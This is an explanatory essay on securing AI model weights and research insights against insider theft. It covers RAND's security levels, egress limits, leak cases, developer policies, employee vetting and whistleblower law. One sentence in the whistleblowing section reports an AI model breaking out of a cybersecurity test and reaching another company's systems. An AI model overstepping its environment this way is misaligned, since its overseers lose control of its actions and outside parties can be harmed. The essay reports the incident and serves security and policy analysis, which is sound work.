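Most of the recent leakers carried out paper, a method that would not work for stealing an advanced AI model. Such a model consists of its weights, an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Like Manning's cables and Snowden's documents, weights are files on servers that some employees can reach, but they differ from documents in ways that change which defences work.

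### How weights differ from an archive

A thief interrupted halfway through copying an archive still has half the documents, any of which may be valuable, but half of a model's weights will usually not run at all. An alarm on the third day of Manning's download would have come too late to protect tens of thousands of cables, whereas an alarm at any time before a thief finishes copying the weights might prevent the whole loss.

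The American research organisation RAND warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a quarter of a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities if the model is built from many specialised parts, as some are. It doubted that 1 per cent would be of much use, but cautioned that this could change.

A thief can also use stolen weights without understanding any of the numbers in them, whereas journalists spent months working through the cables and Snowden's files, deciding what they meant and which names to remove. The developer could not monitor or restrict the thief's use of the model. Running a model costs far less than training it. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and less than half a cent for producing about 750 words with it.

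The thief does need suitable hardware to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers), stored at two bytes each, fills the memory of about 25 large AI processors. That requirement would stop most employees from running a stolen copy at home, but it would not stop a company, a state, or someone able to rent the processors.

After documents leak, a government can still limit the harm, for instance by warning the people named in them. A developer has few such options, because it cannot recall, correct or switch off a copy of the weights that someone else holds. The copy loses value as newer models overtake it, much as combat reports become less sensitive with time, but it can still be used to do the same harm.

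Defenders' biggest advantage is that hardly anyone needs to read the weights. Intelligence analysts have to read documents to do their jobs, but users of a model need only its answers, and most researchers need only the results of their experiments. A developer can therefore apply the need-to-know rule to weights much more strictly than the Army could apply it to SIPRNet. Stricter limits should hardly hinder whistleblowers, who would need e-mails and test results rather than weights to prove wrongdoing.

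### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing LLaMA and Miqu.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then people all over the world had them. Within days, programmers were running the smallest version on ordinary laptops.

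In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed it was an old Mistral model. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer that had received early access. The leaked version was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy but not recover it.

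Meta and Mistral had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into either company. Security on their own servers could not have protected those copies. The person who leaked Miqu was an insider at another organisation, and whoever leaked LLaMA probably had approved access or got the files from someone who did.

The consequences were mild. Researchers did a good deal of useful work with LLaMA, and Meta released its successor for anyone to download that July, so the company evidently did not consider the leak a disaster. These cases are good evidence that weights cannot be recalled, but we can't infer much from them about how much harm the theft of a more dangerous model would do.

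### How long a copy would take

Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up 2.1 terabytes, enough to fill 3,000 CDs of 700 megabytes. Manning needed only one disc for the records of two wars. At ten minutes a disc, burning 3,000 would take nearly three weeks without a break.

Discs are an old technology, though, and 2.1 terabytes fits on one portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a common speed in offices, an insider could copy out the whole model in under five hours. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy would take 210 days.

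A limit based on a model's full size is unsafe, because the model still works reasonably well with each parameter stored in four bits instead of sixteen. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a thief needs to copy at most a tenth of the model's in-memory size, and preferably to assume even less.

| What a thief needs | Size | Uncapped, at 1 gigabit per second | Cap of 10 gigabytes a day | Cap of 5 per cent of the full size a year |
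|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 2.1 terabytes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 210 days | 20 years |
| Four bits per parameter | 525 gigabytes | 70 minutes | 53 days | 5 years |
| A tenth of the full size | 210 gigabytes | 28 minutes | 21 days | 2 years |

The last column uses a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, which RAND gives as an example for developers facing foreign intelligence agencies. On RAND's cautious assumption, copying the weights under that cap would take only three weeks.

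Even 210 days would not be enough if nobody looked at the traffic. Snowden copied files for about ten months, by the House Intelligence Committee's dates. A cap gives security staff time to notice a theft, but someone still has to investigate when an account keeps using its full allowance.

The same cap would not have stopped Manning, who downloaded only about 9.8 gigabytes of cables in total over the five busiest days. Egress limits suit model weights because the weights are so large.

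Model weights are also too large to copy by the methods more recent leakers used. Four bits can be written as one character, so at 3,000 characters a page, even the compressed model would fill 350 million printed pages.

### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. It identified 38 ways an attacker could steal a developer's weights. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

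| Level | Attackers it should stop | Most they would spend on one operation | Examples of added protection for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Encrypted storage on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | $1 million | Few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by several people |
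| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | $10 million | Limits on output built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Complete isolation from other networks, except for models in public use |

RAND first includes insiders at security level 3 (SL3), alongside criminal groups that usually have much more money and expertise. It groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment. It calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a developer that has reached only SL2. Manning and Snowden would both belong at SL3, since they already had access and spent almost nothing.

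RAND also recommended two separate layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, with each layer able to hold if all the others failed. SL5 was not yet possible, and RAND thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore a useful common vocabulary, but a developer that adopts all the SL4 measures cannot be sure they would stop a state.

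### What the defences cost researchers

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. At SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 should be able to make copies. Alarms are also more useful when fewer people have access. If one person in 50 is a leaker, anyone the hypothetical 99 per cent detector flags has about a 67 per cent chance of being that person, compared with 0.1 per cent if there is one leaker among 100,000.

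Limiting the number of people with access to the weights means that more researchers have to wait for someone else to run an experiment or repair a fault. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, now also have accounts on company systems, so any limit has to include them.

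Centralising copies of the weights leaves a developer with fewer places to guard. At SL2, researchers may still copy weights between servers, as long as the company finds and protects every copy. At SL3, they cannot make copies themselves, and each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The restriction is inconvenient for teams that want to experiment on their own machines, but it addresses the kind of risk that the State Department accepted when it relied on other agencies to protect its cables.

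A restricted interface lets researchers use the weights without reading them. RAND describes three versions, and each suits different work:

- Researchers use only functions that the security team has approved, such as sending in text and getting an answer, or sending in corrections during training. The security team has to consider what a function could reveal if someone called it millions of times, so approving new ones is slow.
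- Researchers run any code they like, but the system limits how much data comes out. They have to plan their experiments around an allowance.
- Researchers work freely in a sealed room with no network connection and no personal devices. This resembles a SCIF and is expensive to provide for many people.

RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging and interpretability research meet none of these conditions, because they give the user full access to the weights. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, partly to find out whether it is safe. A developer that restricted access to its weights without rebuilding those tools would therefore obstruct some of its own safety research.

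The allowances also need to be set carefully. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might receive one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need almost 44 years to extract a four-bit copy of Mistral Large 4. But RAND's example allows up to 50 accounts, and an attacker who controlled them all could finish in less than 11 months. RAND also suggests a safer limit, which caps total output at 1 per cent of the weights a year. For a model of this size, two researchers using their full allowances would exceed that cap.

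Two-person control, which the NSA struggled to apply even to its server rooms, should work better for weights than for documents. People rarely have a legitimate reason to copy a full model, so a colleague can easily question a request to do so. RAND also recommends that two people approve any change to the code that controls access. At SL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Researchers therefore have to wait even for harmless changes.

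Egress limits caused what RAND calls a "heated debate". Some experts considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The disagreement is easier to understand when a model has customers, because their answers count towards the limit. In RAND's example for SL4, hardware caps all data leaving the protected system at 5 per cent of the size of the weights a year. For Mistral Large 4 that is about 288 megabytes a day, enough for only about 29,000 users if each received roughly 1,900 words a day. A developer could serve more people by running more copies of the model, each with its own cap, but it would then have more copies to guard.

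Such a cap is much more practical for a research system than for a popular chatbot. For the chatbot, it would be better to restrict the kind of data that can leave, so that the system sends out answers but never weights. RAND said the right threshold needed more research.

RAND's experts agreed far more about confidential computing. This technique keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor, which runs only code that the developer has checked and signed. Even the machine's administrator should not be able to read the weights, whereas Snowden could read the files on the servers he maintained.

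In mid-2024 the technique was still immature on AI processors, and those versions did not protect against someone who could physically tamper with the chip. It also slows experiments, because researchers cannot run a code change immediately if every version must be checked and signed. It therefore seems better suited to finished models than to ones researchers are still changing every day.

### What developers promise about insiders

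*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists protecting model weights as a shared component, but the developers differ in how much protection they promise and against which attackers.

In 2025 Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend security levels from roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. To meet SL3, a developer would have to defend against its own staff. But DeepMind's levels were recommendations, which are weaker than commitments. OpenAI listed general security measures instead of a RAND level, which makes its promise harder to compare.

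Anthropic had its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The standard required strong protection against theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic left protection against states to ASL-4.

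That version took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the range of insiders the standard covered. Previously the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision" to a footnote, which now excluded all "sophisticated insiders" as well as those compromised by a state. The term applied to employees with access to the systems that process model weights. By a similar definition, Manning would have been a sophisticated insider because she had an account on SIPRNet.

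Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and put the ASL-3 standard into effect for the first time. The timing looks bad, because the company had narrowed its promise just before it had to keep it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the change was minor, because they do not know how many employees had the relevant access. The exclusion left a small gap if only a handful had it, but if most of the technical staff did, the standard omitted the people best placed to steal the weights.

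When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it reported that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had introduced an early form of egress limits. Both measures also hinder insiders, even though the standard excluded employees with direct access. That exclusion may have been more honest than claiming protection the company could not guarantee. Even so, ASL-3 promised less than RAND's SL3 on the threat that most resembles Manning and Snowden.

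Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, commit to stating which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on this code. Anthropic signed the code in the summer of 2025, along with OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Developers have considerable freedom in how they meet their security goal, so signing does not show how well a company would stop an employee with access.

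Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. It had originally hoped to work with governments on safeguards too difficult for one company, and it acknowledged that only parts of its plan had worked out. The new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is organised around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review. The 2025 footnote is therefore better evidence of what the company was willing to promise then than of how well it protects weights now.

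Contractors' access remains a weak point. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access, on the day the company began a limited release. This is much less serious than copying the model's weights, because the developer can cut off the intruders. But like Snowden's case, it shows that organisations have to control contractors' access as carefully as employees'.

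### Why ideas are harder to contain

AI developers also have secrets that are more like the documents Manning and Snowden copied than model weights are. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. An insight might be a more efficient model design, a better way to choose training data, or a trick for getting more accurate answers from a finished system.

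These insights can be very valuable. Among language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model, whereas a stolen insight may improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But the insight is worth little without the computing power, data and engineers to use it, and rivals may discover it independently within weeks.

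Insights cannot be kept on a few guarded servers as weights can, because researchers write them in code and documents, discuss them in messages and remember them when they go home. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most modern language models, could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party. An egress limit cannot stop insights from leaking, since a page of notes takes up about three kilobytes and a cap of 10 gigabytes a day would let more than three million pages through.

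The study identifies 44 ways of obtaining insights without permission. Its experts were most worried about people, including employees who say too much at conferences and former employees who take their knowledge to another company. Some leaks are accidental. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026.

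Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence. It divides secrets into separate groups and gives each person access to as few as possible, which makes it a stricter form of the need-to-know rule that failed on SIPRNet. At the second of their five levels, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. At the third, the company sets up formal compartments with lists of authorised people, bans removable media and monitors how information moves between groups.

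The researchers also warn that a company's own AI tools can undermine these divisions. A coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to someone on another team, even if nobody meant to give that person access.

Compartments create scientific problems as well as practical ones. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, much as intelligence analysts were supposed to do after the September 11 attacks. A company that keeps its teams apart may protect its existing insights but produce fewer new ones.

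Security measures become much more expensive and disruptive at the top two levels, which aim to stop state agencies. The fourth level includes restrictions on travel, reviews of what employees publish and searches as they leave secure rooms. The fifth bans remote work on protected insights and includes living quarters on site. Experts disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified these measures, though they generally did not dispute the threat or the expense and disruption. A developer can avoid much of this trade-off for weights by locking up the file and letting researchers work through a restricted interface, but no such interface exists for what researchers know.

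## Monitoring and reporting channels for staff at AI developers

A company cannot restrict access to what its researchers already know, so it also has to hire carefully and notice when an employee becomes a risk. The government uses security clearances and continuous vetting for this. Private employers have fewer powers, especially in California, where several leading AI developers are based.

| Subject | US clearance investigation | Private employer in California |
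|---|---|---|
| Past jobs and references | Investigators question former employers and people the applicant did not name | Allowed, with written consent if an outside firm does the checking |
| Criminal record | Part of the investigation | Usually only after a conditional job offer |
| Debts | Part of the investigation | Only for certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets |
| Polygraph | The CIA and the NSA use it | Federal law bars nearly all private employers from using it in hiring |
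| Mental health | The questionnaire asks about it | No questions before an offer, and limited ones afterwards |
| Foreign ties | Investigators may count them against the applicant | The employer may ask about conflicts of interest but generally may not reject people for their national origin |
| Checks after hiring | Automated searches of government and commercial records | No access to many of those records |

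These limits matter less than they might seem. Snowden passed his polygraphs, and the most important steps his 2011 reinvestigation skipped were ones any employer can take, such as calling his last supervisor. A company can cancel people's old access when they change jobs, which might have kept Snowden away from his former desk. It can also remove someone from sensitive work for overturning a table of computers, without asking about their mental health.

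Some of the most useful checks come after hiring. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he pasted material from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he took a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founded another. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. A background check before Google hired him in 2019 could not have found any of this, but an employer can ask staff about second jobs and compare badge records with travel records.

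### What developers say about vetting

AI developers publish little about how they vet their staff. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its vetting, limited who could discuss certain projects and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are supposed to run background checks on employees and contractors who could access the weights of unreleased models. The code leaves much of the detail to the companies.

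In October 2026 US Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon to find out what counterintelligence measures the leading AI developers had and how they controlled employees' access, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He cited Ding's conviction but no new case of espionage.

Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a bill on the subject a week earlier. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that the bill would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that used a model from such a developer. They would have to describe their vetting, access controls and protection of model weights when bidding, recertify the information at least every 90 days, and report any acute national security risk within 72 hours.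 The Pentagon would learn more about company security, but the requirements are mostly about reporting, so a company could comply while vetting its staff poorly.

### Limits on monitoring

American employers may generally monitor company accounts and devices, especially if they have told staff that they do. But from January 2027, employers in California may not use AI-powered surveillance tools to infer or predict an employee's emotional state, according to the National Law Review's *California Employment Law Update for 2027* (2026). A Californian company would therefore take a risk by using an AI system to measure employees' "despondence and grumpiness", which the White House budget office asked about in 2011.

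From July 2027, a second California law will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely mainly on one, a person must check its output against the underlying data. This should add little work for a careful security team, which would have to investigate anyway because most of the people a detector flags will be innocent. Neither law appears to prevent a developer from recording who copies its model weights.

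### Why the case for whistleblowing rarely covers weights

A leaked e-mail might show that managers released a model knowing it had failed a safety test, and the model's weights would seldom add to that proof.

In exceptional cases, weights could help prove that a developer had hidden a backdoor in a model or released a different version from the one it tested. But an inspector could examine the model on the company's own servers. A whistleblower worried about tampering could record the file's hash, a short string calculated from its contents that can't be used to run the model. Inspectors could then use the hash to check whether the company had substituted another file.

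An employee who believes that a model should be public has a different argument, because that employee wants to release the weights themselves. The employee might think that open models let independent researchers find faults and stop a few companies from becoming too powerful. These are serious arguments, and researchers did useful work with LLaMA after it leaked. If the model is no more dangerous than models already available for download, a leak may do little harm beyond the developer's commercial loss.

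But the employee can argue for release without taking the file. The company may well be wrong to keep the model private, but it can change its mind later. A leaker makes a decision for everyone that cannot be undone because, as RAND points out, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

The number of people with access makes this worse. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a "unilateralist's curse", in which any member of a group can act alone and the most optimistic member therefore decides for all of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model would be a mistake, that 50 people can copy it, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that at least one does so is:

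1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent.

With 20 people, it falls to 33 per cent. Colleagues influence one another, so their mistakes are not really independent, which would usually lower both figures. Still, an employee whose trusted colleagues all oppose a release should take that as evidence against it.

### Exit agreements and open letters

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

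OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the threat to take back shares, but Vox then published company documents he had signed that allowed it. A promise not to criticise does little to protect secrets, since confidentiality agreements already cover those. It mainly stops people from expressing opinions that reveal nothing confidential.

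That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories objected that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They agreed that if companies created an adequate anonymous process that reached the board, regulators and an independent expert body, employees should try it before going public. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to tell the public.

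An employee who pushes for stricter security may also be accused of leaking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said he had warned board members that the company's defences against foreign theft were inadequate. By his account, OpenAI told him he was fired for leaking a planning document, which he had shared with outside researchers after removing sensitive parts. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

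More recent disputes are just as hard for outsiders to judge. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. In June a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it had fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

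Open dissent has grown, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing such a letter exposes no model weights or confidential files, and a company would find it much harder to punish hundreds of people than one. But a letter only conveys its signatories' views, so employees who know of a particular failed test still need a safe way to give someone the evidence.

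### The channels open in late 2026

An employee with such evidence may have several routes, depending on the job, the country and the kind of problem.

| Route | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, rules on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers | In force since January 2026 |
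| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected violations of law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security lapses, violations of law and substantial dangers | Congress, federal authorities, managers | Pending |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Company channels and authorities; the public in some cases | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

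Developers have their own policies in addition to these laws. The promises in these policies are useful, but the company can rewrite them. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published a full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and in it the company promised that no exit agreement would stop them from raising safety concerns.

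California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process. Under the text published by FindLaw, the developer must update the person who reported every month and inform its directors every quarter, except any accused in the report. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. That rule would help someone in the dismissed executive's position, if the law covered her, because employers rarely admit to retaliation.

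SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrow. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition of a covered employee could be read to include anyone working on information security or only part of a safety team. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve specific dangers, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

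In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had predicted the breakout might have struggled to argue that it would cause $1 billion in damage. The employee would have had a better case for protection if the company had also been breaking its published safety framework, because any employee in California may report a violation of law.

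That second route is also more useful for concerns about model weights. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. An engineer who finds that a company is not following its framework can report this to the attorney general without copying any weights.

California's SB 53 lost its protections for contractors on its way through the legislature, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This is a serious gap because developers often hire outsiders to test their models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also weakened other safeguards. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000, though a successful lawsuit could cost a company far more. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to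 intervene when a danger breaks no law. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Senator Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring a threat of 50 deaths. It would also protect people who report security lapses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, so it would fit a complaint like Aschenbrenner's. A worker who won a case could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

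Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill could still pass after that change because it has sponsors in both parties.

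A broader House proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). That could remove some SB 53 duties whose violation Californian employees can now report.

In November 2025 the European Union's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. Since August 2026 the EU's general directive on whistleblowers has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and whistleblowers' relatives who work in the same field. It also protects disclosure to the public if the authorities fail to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

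The directive also protects whistleblowers from liability for acquiring their evidence, unless acquiring it was itself a crime, and lets them disclose confidential information that they reasonably think is necessary to reveal a breach. A few test reports would often meet that condition, but a full copy of a model almost never would. The main gap is geographical, since an engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office but probably cannot use European law to contest a dismissal in California.

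### Whether good channels reduce leaks

Supporters of better channels argue that most people with a serious concern want someone to fix the problem, and go outside the organization only when nobody does. Some evidence supports this. In 2010 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published interviews with people who had exposed fraud at drug companies. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to resolve the matter internally. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch later found that American companies with more reports to their internal hotlines subsequently faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements.

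Neither study measured leaks. The first covered only people who eventually took their complaints outside, so it doesn't show how many others were satisfied by an internal answer. In the second, well-run companies may have had both busier hotlines and fewer problems. Reporting channels also do nothing to stop people like Ding, who wanted to profit, or Teixeira, who shared secrets with friends. They help less when the complaint is about policy. An employee who thinks the whole company is moving too fast may get a prompt, polite reply and still want to leak.

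Reporting channels probably prevent some leaks by people with a specific, fixable complaint. They are worth having even if they prevent none, because they may alert the company or a regulator to a danger in time to act.

Heavy monitoring could undo some of this benefit. In July 2026, Senator Grassley's office published his letter about claims that Meta had disparaged whistleblowers as "leakers" and fired two who had cooperated with the Senate (*Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*, 2026). A former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, also alleges that Meta sent someone to watch her at a literary festival in Wales. Employees who hear these allegations may keep quiet whether or not they are true.

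Research on monitoring partly supports that worry. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism had fallen by about 20 per cent after Snowden's disclosures, presumably because readers feared drawing attention. Chase Thiel and colleagues reported in 2022 that employees who were told of electronic surveillance cheated more on an experimental task than those who were not. The researchers thought that monitored people felt less responsible for their conduct. Neither result comes from an AI company, and someone guarding model weights may accept surveillance that an ordinary office worker would resent.

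Restricting access to a model makes it harder for staff to report problems anonymously. If only 50 people can reach the model, investigators can find a thief more easily, but managers can also guess more easily who reported a problem with it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly stop companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. A developer could reduce the risk by opening the reporting channel to all staff and having an outside firm receive the reports, with identifying details removed before managers see them.

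A developer could also concentrate its monitoring on the servers that hold the model weights. A security team can record every attempt to copy a two-terabyte file without reading anyone's e-mail to a regulator. Protecting algorithmic insights is harder, because a stolen idea might be in the same messages where employees discuss their worries.
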